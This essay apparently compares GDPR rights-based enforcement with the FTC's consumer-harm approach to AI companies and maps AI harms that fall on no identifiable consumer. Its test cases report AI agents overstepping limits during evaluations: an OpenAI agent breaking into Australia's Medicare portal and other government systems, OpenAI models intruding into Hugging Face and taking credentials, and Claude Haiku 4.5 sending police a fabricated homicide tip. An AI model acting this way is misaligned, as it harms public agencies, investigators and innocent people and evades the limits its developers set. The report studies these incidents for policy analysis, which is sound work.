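The settlement also affected companies that had not signed it. YouTube began requiring everyone who uploads a video to say whether it is for children. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), Disney's 2025 settlement with the FTC was over videos it had failed to label correctly under this system.

But the YouTube case is weak evidence about the consumer-harm foundation, because the children's privacy statute does not depend on injury. There seems to be no comparable study of an ordinary Section 5 order over a broken promise. Companies' lawyers read FTC settlements to learn what the agency expects, so an order against one firm may well influence its rivals, but that effect has not been measured either.

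### Compliance on paper

The legal scholar Ari Waldman doubts that the commitment Bamberger and Mulligan heard about affects the products. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), as Miller recounts, he argues that the engineers who build products and the lawyers who write privacy notices have a much narrower idea of privacy than the chief privacy officer, and that many think it means giving notice or keeping data secure. Engineers also have little reason to change a design if they think the company is unlikely to get into trouble.

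Waldman later developed this into a broader argument about both legal systems. Privacy laws use vague terms such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which companies have to interpret. Their compliance staff turn these terms into things that are easy to produce and show, such as policies, training courses, impact assessments and audits. Regulators and courts then accept these as evidence that the company obeyed the law, even if it handles data much as it did before. The GDPR encourages this by making firms demonstrate compliance, and FTC orders do so by requiring privacy programmes and outside assessments. For example, Facebook's outside assessor judged its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. The FTC later accused Facebook of breaking its 2012 order during a period that included those two years.

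Consent banners fit Waldman's argument well. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that most websites seeking consent in 2018 made refusal harder than acceptance. A visitor could accept everything by clicking "OK", but had to open another menu to refuse. Other researchers found websites that loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from the five most common suppliers on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In a small experiment, they also found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. A company's consent records therefore may not show what its visitors wanted.

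The evidence on requests for data is less gloomy. Johnson describes a test in which Sørum and Presthus asked 15 firms for copies of the personal data they held. Almost all replied quickly and supplied data, though not everything the GDPR requires them to include, so the requests produced more than compliance documents. The sample is small, however, and noyb's long-running complaint against YouTube shows that some requests go much worse.

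The fall in cloud storage is even harder to reconcile with the idea that firms comply only on paper, since a firm can write a better policy without storing less data. Firms seem most likely to stop at paperwork when real compliance is expensive and nobody checks. Online advertising met both conditions in 2018. Research that Johnson cites found that an advertisement sells for about twice as much when the buyer can identify the user's browser across websites. For some websites, obeying the GDPR strictly might have cost more than the maximum fine.

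Section 5 generally doesn't require companies to show consent banners or answer access requests, so it offers no equivalent test of either. The problem of compliance on paper takes a different form there. The deception test holds a company only to its own promises, so the company can often comply by rewriting its privacy policy without changing its practices.

### How much is due to the legal foundation?

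The GDPR studies measure what happened when the EU strengthened a rights-based law that many companies had been ignoring. None of them compares having such a law with having none. The 1995 directive already treated privacy as a fundamental right and required a legal ground for processing personal data. In May 2018 the GDPR added much larger fines, stricter consent rules and more record-keeping duties. Johnson cites research suggesting that, before the GDPR, some privacy laws were enforced so little that companies could reasonably choose not to comply.

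The best evidence that fines mattered comes from websites with few European users. Johnson and colleagues found that these sites dropped more vendors than sites with mostly European audiences, although a French visitor had the same rights on both. They suggest this is because the GDPR bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, which gives companies that earn little of their revenue in Europe much more reason to be careful. For example, two companies with worldwide revenues of €1 billion could each be fined up to €40 million. That is 80% of European revenue for a company that earns €50 million from European users, but only about 4% for one that earns €900 million.

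The strictness of the regulator may also matter. Several studies that Johnson reviews found larger effects in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, and SIEPR reports that websites in more lenient countries brought their vendors back sooner. These findings all rely on a 2008 survey of how strict companies thought their regulators were. Using the same survey, Demirer and colleagues found that storage fell by about six percentage points more in the stricter countries, but the difference could be due to chance.

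The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day in May 2018, which also makes its effect hard to separate from that of any later shock to the European economy. The comparison countries were affected too, because many international companies applied their new practices worldwide. If American firms also cut back on data because of the GDPR, the gap between the two groups understates its effect.

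A law's breadth is the hardest factor to separate from its legal foundation. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, so it affected manufacturers that no regulator had investigated, whereas an FTC order binds one company. But a legislature could impose equally broad duties without calling them rights, and it could attach small fines to a law about fundamental rights, as many European countries did before 2018. Comparing American states would avoid some of these problems, since they share a national economy and the same FTC. Their laws still differ in more than their foundation, though. Illinois's biometric privacy act, for example, differs from its neighbours' laws partly because it lets people sue for fixed sums.

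The evidence can support only a claim about the effect of requiring firms to have permission or another justification before they collect data. The travel company could no longer observe 12.5% of its European visitors because websites had to let them refuse tracking, whether or not anyone could show that it had hurt them. Section 5 would not have given them that choice unless a website had promised it. In Europe the requirement came from a rights-based law, but it can come from elsewhere. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps on its devices to ask users before tracking them, including in the United States, where no general federal law required it.

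## What has each done about AI companies' treatment of users and their data?

European data protection authorities have made several AI companies change how they use personal data, usually within weeks or months. Their only fine over the launch of a generative AI service, €15 million against OpenAI, was overturned in court. In the United States, the FTC has demanded information from AI companies and proposed a new use of the deception test, and nine states have sued OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law in the state suits, all filed since June 2026.

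### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the full authority ratified it the following week, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate.

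On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes, most of them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists what OpenAI had done by then:

- It had expanded its privacy policy and showed it to people before they registered.
- It had created an online form through which anyone could object to the use of their data.
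- It let European users keep their conversations out of its training data.
- It had set up a way for people to have information erased if they considered it inaccurate.

Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) notes that the new information page also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might appear in its training material. An FTC case over a broken promise to users would have been unlikely to lead to such a page.

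Some of the changes were modest. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, only erase them. Its age check asked returning users to confirm that they were adults, or teenagers with a parent's permission, so a child could get past it by lying. OpenAI also did not have to withdraw or retrain its existing model.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had started training its models without identifying a lawful basis, had told people too little about the use of their data, and had no adequate way of checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 breach and had not run a public information campaign the regulator had ordered. The November decision required a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television,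 newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI called Italy's €15 million fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). That implies revenue of about €750,000, but the GDPR's limits on fines don't depend on national revenue.

In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base, which made the Irish authority the lead under the one-stop shop. The Garante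 issued its fine nine months later.

The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the file on violations it thought were continuing and kept those it thought had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this division. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which advised that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The judge added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the violations before it knew which authority should handle them.

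Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland cannot, a company could escape liability by opening an EU office while under investigation. The analysis gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base that about a dozen authorities are investigating. DeepSeek could stop all of these investigations by setting up a recognised base a month before the first fine.

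The Board's 2019 advice supports the first view, because transferring a case to an authority that could not decide it would make little sense. But the advice does not bind the courts, and the Court of Rome did not have to rule on Ireland's powers. By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court also annulled the €746 million fine on Amazon. It largely upheld the findings of violations but found that the authority had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

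### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

The Italian dispute did not settle when a company may train a model on personal data. The Irish authority asked the EDPB this question, and the EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

The Board first considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's authority had argued earlier that year that a large language model does not, because it stores numerical relationships between fragments of words and not records about people. The Board was stricter, saying that a developer that calls its model anonymous must show that there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting the personal data used in training, whether by attacking the model or by asking it questions. Extraction is possible because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. If the developer can show this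 chance is insignificant, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, though it still applies to any personal data that users type in.

The Board applied the usual three-step test for legitimate interests as a lawful basis, and gave developing a chatbot that assists users as an example of an interest that could qualify. A developer can improve its position in the balancing step by excluding certain websites from data collection, letting people object before training starts, and filtering the model's answers.

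The Board also said that a company adopting another developer's unlawfully trained model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, however, the original violation does not make later use unlawful. A developer could therefore break the law during training and still keep a valuable product, unless an authority uses its power to order the model erased. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum was harsher in this respect, because it required the company to delete its models whether or not anyone could recover a face from them.

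### Meta's pause and X's retreat

In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It planned to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. After talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to postpone the training. While it was on hold, the authority requested an opinion from the EDPB.

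Meta resumed its plan in May 2025, almost a year later. By then it had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum concludes that these conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems too generous, because Meta still used people's posts without asking for consent, which had been noyb's main complaint. Meta also warned that it might still process information other users had posted about people who objected.

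A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on users' posts. The court refused in May 2025, a few days before the training was due to start. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. The European system therefore delayed Meta and won better terms for its users, but did not require Meta to get their consent first.

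Even those terms went beyond what Americans received. Meta was already training on American users' public posts when it paused in Europe. It offered Americans no comparable right to object, and Section 5 did not require one.

The social network X made a larger concession. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked Ireland's High Court to urgently order X to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Italy's authority has gone further with DeepSeek, whose chatbot it has blocked since January 2025. In both cases the authority interrupted the company's use of data without having to defend a fine.

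### The pending reform of the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's separate provisions delaying parts of the AI Act have already become law. Two of the proposed GDPR changes would matter a great deal to AI developers. One would write legitimate interests into the GDPR as a basis for AI training, and the other would narrow the definition of personal data.

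The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and accepted the first change in modified form. Under a new Article 88bis, a company could process personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of a legitimate interest, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. People would keep their right to object. The Council also wants to allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

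The Council rejected the Commission's second proposed change, under which information that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal data for every company that held it. A hospital, for example, might replace patients' names with codes and give the records to an AI developer, but keep the list that links the codes to the names. The Commission's wording would have made it easier for the developer to treat those records as outside the GDPR. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected, and the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on how companies should replace identifying details.

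The governments' main argument is economic. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who announced the agreement, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while maintaining the law's goals. The AI provision would also reduce legal uncertainty for developers, who already rely on legitimate interests but have to defend that choice to each authority or court that questions it.

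In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement, Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, including those of people who have never used the companies' products. It expects the largest American firms to benefit most because they have collected the most data over recent decades. It dismisses the Council's added safeguards, arguing that the duties they refer to would apply anyway. It also criticises the Commission for proposing the change without first assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

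The dispute is about whether Article 88bis would replace the balancing step or only confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest. The provision refers to the existing legal basis in Article 6, under which people's rights can still override the company's interest. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 would remain the basis. noyb reads the provision as assuming that the company's interest prevails, which probably overstates the legal change. The practical change could still be considerable, because authorities and courts may hesitate to rule against a use of data that the law specifically mentions. Adding a sentence to the provision to say that the balancing step still applies in full would settle most of the dispute.

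Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl. Germany's reported objections were about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, which may explain why noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision.

The Council's position is not yet law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October and that the Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a final text with the Council and Commission.

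### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC began investigating OpenAI a few months after the Garante did. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the agency had sent to the company. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices, or had otherwise harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked about the March 2023 bug, the sources of OpenAI's training data, and complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about people.

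The FTC was therefore interested in some of the same conduct as the Garante. But it could not itself order OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT during its investigation. It would have had to persuade a court that it was likely to prove deception or unfairness. The FTC has not announced a case resulting from the 2023 demand, though in 2026 it opened another investigation that also covers safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

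In September 2025 the FTC turned to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, partner or fictional character. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, enforce age limits, make money from users' attention, and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting any company of breaking the law. An earlier study of social media took almost four years from the first orders to the final report.

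Companies may change their products before a study ends. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. It was also facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or been harmed, so the FTC's orders were probably only part of the reason.

### Is it deceptive to steer a chatbot's answers?

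Until 2026, the FTC's AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim to offer a "robot lawyer". The policy statement it proposed in July 2026 goes further. Inside Privacy (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies tell users, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers, within the limits of the technology.
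2. Reasonable users expect the systems to pursue that aim.
3. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue a different aim, without telling users, may therefore deceive them.

The company could avoid liability by disclosing the other aim prominently, but not by mentioning it in the small print. The FTC uses the same reasoning to claim that Section 5 could override some state AI laws. Colorado, for example, can hold AI developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. In the FTC's view, a developer that alters its system's answers to avoid that liability could be deceiving users. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address this question.

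Groups that usually disagree about regulation have criticised the proposal. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that disobeying one would be more likely to violate Section 5. EPIC also argues that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that the FTC is trying to do through a policy statement what Congress has repeatedly declined to do.

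The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises a more basic objection in *Comments* (2026), written with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for developers to depart from. A newly trained language model only continues text, and developers make it useful through further training that reflects their choices about what a good answer is. The three groups argue that the First Amendment protects these choices, much as it protects a newspaper's. They warn that a future commission could use the same power to punish answers it disliked about vaccines or climate science.

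The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group generally sceptical of heavy regulation, supports a single national AI policy and agrees that Section 5 of the FTC Act covers AI companies. But it doubts that the companies have made the promise the FTC relies on. OpenAI, for example, says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and other developers give similar warnings. ICLE also knows of no state AI law that would require a company to violate the FTC Act, so it considers the case for overriding state law weak.

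ICLE's point about warnings is only a partial answer to the FTC, because a user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still not know that its developer has deliberately biased it. If a company advertises impartial travel advice but trains its chatbot to favour hotels that pay it, a warning about mistakes is no defence. That would be an ordinary deception case, and EFF and its co-authors accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims.

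The theory is much weaker when applied to Colorado's law. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions may rate women lower because the company used to favour men. Correcting this could make the tool better at identifying good candidates, so reducing discrimination does not necessarily make a system less accurate. The FTC would have to show what users expected in each case. It would also have to decide which answers to contested political questions were accurate, the role that EFF and ICLE most want to deny it.

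### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have focused on user safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their central claim, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

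The states focus on what OpenAI said about its product, which avoids some of the difficulties with the FTC's proposal. They need evidence that the company's assurances of safety were likely to mislead people, but they don't need to prove that a chatbot's answer was politically biased or that its words were themselves unlawful. OpenAI can respond that "safe" was a general aspiration and that it openly described the product's limits. Internal test results will probably be important, because a broad assurance is harder to defend if the company knew of a specific danger.

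The injuries alleged are also far more serious than those in most privacy cases. If the states can prove that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, they will have little trouble showing that its safety mattered to consumers. Proving that it contributed could be difficult, since many things can lead to a suicide. State consumer protection laws generally allow penalties for a first violation, so OpenAI could face penalties that the FTC usually could not impose under Section 5 alone.

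### Speed and results

| Action | Legal basis | Speed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | No lawful basis, poor information, no age checks | Order within 10 days of the bug; changes within another 29 | New notices and objection forms; fine annulled |
| Ireland and Meta | Doubts about legitimate interests | Pause before training began | Training resumed after almost a year, with more safeguards |
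| Ireland and X | Urgent court application over training data | About a month | X stopped using the posts |
| FTC and OpenAI | Possible deception or unfairness | More than three years since the 2023 demand | No case announced |
| FTC and companion chatbots | Power to study an industry | Orders in September 2025 | Character.AI restricted minors, also under pressure from lawsuits |
| Nine states and OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety | First suit three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch | Pending |

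The rights-based foundation worked faster mainly because authorities could demand a justification before anyone had proved an injury, as Italy's Garante did with ChatGPT. The threat of losing access to a market also made companies act more quickly than fines did. But the comparison favours Europe partly because its cases were easier to prove. An authority can establish fairly easily that a privacy notice is missing, whereas the American states have to investigate what a chatbot told vulnerable people and what the company knew about it.

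Europe's faster action also did little to address the kind of harm alleged in the state suits. The Garante raised the lack of age checks in 2023, but the GDPR gave it no obvious way to judge whether ChatGPT's replies to a suicidal teenager were safe. The states' deception claims address that danger directly, but the states brought them only after people had allegedly died.

Nearly all these actions protect either a company's users or people whose data it used. The main exception is the allegation that ChatGPT assisted violence, since the person attacked may never have used it or appeared in its training data. Even in that case, the states' legal claim is that OpenAI misled its customers.

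## Which harms from capable AI fall on no identifiable consumer?

The victim of a chatbot-assisted attack is easy to identify but may never have used the chatbot. If people use AI to flood a court with fabricated evidence, they damage the court, and there may be no individual victim. Neither harm falls on an identifiable consumer, but for different reasons, so a law that covers one may not cover the other.

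### Four situations

The simplest case is an injured bystander. A driverless delivery van hits a cyclist, or a chatbot tells an employer that a stranger has a criminal record. Both victims are identifiable and can describe their losses, but neither bought anything from the company involved.

In other situations the victims are customers, but each loses too little to notice. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers its 50 million users towards slightly more expensive products, and each pays €2 more over a year, for a total loss of €100 million. If writing a complaint takes half an hour and a person's time is worth €15 an hour, complaining costs €7.50, nearly four times the €2 lost. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness already covers small losses spread across many people.

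The injured party can also be an institution or society as a whole. Suppose someone uses AI to send a city's planning office 200,000 invented objections to a housing scheme. The office can no longer tell what residents think. The residents lose a working public consultation, but none of them can show a loss that their neighbours don't share.

Finally, a serious risk may not have hurt anyone yet. Suppose a company's carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. A factory that killed ten people every year would soon face inspectors and bereaved families. The careless company has a 99.5% chance of getting through 50 years without an accident, during which its record would look the same as a safe company's. If 100 companies each ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years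 would be about 9.5%.

Such a company also has too little financial reason to be careful. If we value each life at €10 million, it imposes an expected loss of €100 million a year on other people. But a company worth €10 billion can't lose more than €10 billion, so its own expected loss is only €1 million a year. Spending €20 million a year to remove the risk would therefore cost the company far more than it saved, even though it would spare other people the expected loss of €100 million.

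These calculations are only as reliable as the 1 in 10,000 estimate, and there is no long record of AI disasters to base it on. If the probability were 1 in 10 million instead, the same accident would cause one expected death per century. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about whether a company is dangerous.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, sorts harms from AI by whose interest they damage. Smuha, a legal scholar, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and uses a biased facial recognition system to illustrate three types:

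- **Individual harm** is the harm to one person, such as a person of colour who suffers discrimination because of the system.
- **Collective harm** is the sum of the harms to everyone in a group, in this case all the people of colour whom the system treats unfairly.
- **Societal harm** is harm to an interest that society holds as a whole. People of every colour have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, even if the system never scans them.

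The cyclist's injury is an individual harm, and the €100 million lost through the shopping assistant is a collective harm because it is the sum of 50 million small losses. The invented objections cause societal harm. A disaster that has not happened is harder to classify, because Smuha's types depend on who is harmed, not when. The 100,000 deaths would be individual and collective harms, but nobody can yet name the people who would die.

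Smuha gives two more examples of societal harm, the use of AI to manipulate voters and its use by officials to decide who gets a welfare benefit or to judge whether an offender will reoffend. Officials may not know enough to tell whether the system's answer is justified, and with a backlog of cases they may have no time to check. Someone wrongly refused a benefit is harmed individually, but if nobody can properly be held to account for such decisions, the rule of law is also weakened for people who never apply for one.

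Societal harm is also harder to trace than most individual harm. It often appears long after a company or agency started using a system, and it usually builds up from many uses, each of which may be fairly harmless. Several organisations may contribute without any one causing the damage alone. Smuha compares this to pollution and looks to environmental law for remedies.

The distinction between collective and societal harm is useful even to someone who thinks that only individuals can be harmed. Such a sceptic could argue that society's interest in a fair election is just the sum of each citizen's interest in one, so societal harm is just collective harm. But the two still differ in practice. The shopping assistant's owner could refund €2 to each user. A fair election is what economists call a public good, because nobody can give it to one citizen without giving it to the neighbours too.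 Nor can anyone work out each citizen's share of the loss when an election is spoiled.

Defining "wrongful" is a more serious difficulty. Political parties have long tailored their messages to different voters, and people disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. Without an agreed standard, a government could call any speech it dislikes a harm to society. Discrimination and fabricated evidence are easier cases because far more people agree that they are wrong.

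### Why complaints may not protect everyone else

In all of Smuha's examples, some individuals suffer harm as well as society. Smuha names three obstacles to relying on those individuals' complaints to stop the practice and so protect everyone.

The *knowledge gap problem* is that people often don't know an AI system has harmed them, or can't prove it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that the employer used an AI system. Even an applicant who finds out would have trouble showing that the system caused the rejection, since the company that built it rarely explains how it works.

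The *threshold problem* is that one person's harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, as with the €2 loss. This obstacle is the easiest to reduce, because a single lawsuit or regulator can act for everybody. But most of the class in the Illinois case against Facebook never claimed the hundreds of dollars available to each of them, so not many people would fill in a form for €2.

The *egocentrism problem* is that people may accept a harmful practice because they get something in return. Their consent seems to give up their own protection and makes it harder for anyone else to object on their behalf. The name is a little unfair, because trading some data for a useful free service can be sensible, and the person may not know that the trade affects anyone else.

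The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, as Smuha recounts, argues that data are relational, so a company can use what it learns from one person to target another who never supplied similar data. Suppose 100,000 people let an app study both their medical records and the way they type. The developer discovers that a certain change in typing often comes before Parkinson's disease, and sells the resulting tool to employers. An employer could then use it on Ben, an employee who has never shown anyone his medical records, by recording how he types at work.

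Ben's refusal to share his medical records doesn't help him, because the developer learned the pattern from other people's records. None of those 100,000 people could have protected him by refusing, since the pattern would be as clear from the remaining 99,999. Viljoen adds to Pałka's criticism by explaining why asking each person for consent cannot prevent this kind of harm: the company asks people other than those who are harmed. The same inference could help Ben if it led him to see a doctor early, so the harm depends on what the employer does with the result.

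### Five test cases

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 and two hypothetical cases cover the situations that are hardest to fit into a customer's complaint. In the three incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing their own models, so no customer was using the product, and none was the target.

| Test case | Who was or could be harmed | Was personal data involved? |
|---|---|---|
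| 1. Medicare portal | A government agency and the public that relies on it | OpenAI found no evidence of it |
| 2. Philadelphia police tip | A police department, a victim's family and possibly an innocent suspect | The known text of the tip named nobody |
| 3. Hugging Face | A company and possibly its customers | Not established |
| 4. Cheap election manipulation (hypothetical) | Voters and society as a whole | In some of the messages |
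| 5. Poorly protected dangerous model (hypothetical) | Anyone, in the future | No |

### Test case 1: the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

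The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but it too reports that the agent did not reach anyone's medical records.

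According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems that month, including Medicare's. The clearest burden fell on the government, which had to investigate and repair the portal and set up a taskforce. Most Australians depend on Medicare, and some may now trust it less, but no patient is known to have lost anything.

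OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email about a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

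The Prime Minister's office therefore learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last nine within the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

### Test case 2: the false tip to Philadelphia police

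On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

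Claude's false tip misled no detective because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If it had reached them, officers might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby. The police also said unsolved cases involve grieving families, who could be distressed to learn that a promising lead was invented.

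Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact".

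Anthropic's description seems right for this one tip, but the impact would be much larger if such tips became common. Suppose a police website receives 20 genuine tips a week and AI agents add 2,000 invented ones. Detectives would have to sort through 100 false tips for every genuine one. A stricter spam filter would help, but it might also discard messages from real witnesses. Smuha describes this kind of harm, in which damage builds up from many small acts.

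### Test case 3: the intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI researchers share models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

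Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew which model was responsible, according to SecurityBrief UK. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused the incident during a test of their cyber capabilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) identified the models in a public notice as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

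Hugging Face is an identifiable victim with its own security staff, and it found the intrusion itself. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not notice theirs and depended on the AI companies to tell them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' earlier activity in response to the Hugging Face incident, so if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the Australian government might have waited even longer to learn of its breach. The knowledge gap can therefore affect a national government as well as an individual.

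### Test case 4: a model that makes election manipulation cheap

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model that can hold persuasive conversations. A small group spends a few thousand euros using it to run 20,000 fake online personas, which talk to 10 million voters before an election. Some messages draw on what the group knows about each voter. The others use no personal data and respond to whatever people are discussing online.

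If one in 200 of these voters switches candidates, 50,000 people change their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 100,000, which is enough to change the winner of an election decided by 60,000 votes. Nobody can identify the 50,000 voters, and most of them will believe they made up their own minds. People who never saw a message are also governed by a candidate who would otherwise have lost. The group that paid for the model has no complaint as a consumer, because the model worked as advertised.

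Smuha points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' data to target voters. The scandal is better evidence that people will attempt such manipulation than that it changes election results, so the one-in-200 figure is an assumption. Even an ineffective campaign could do damage if voters stopped believing that the people they talk to online are real.

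### Test case 5: a dangerous model with weak safeguards

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It uses the model only for its own research and has never offered it to customers. Its security is weak enough that a determined thief could copy the model. The developer has made no public promises about security, and the danger does not depend on anyone's personal data.

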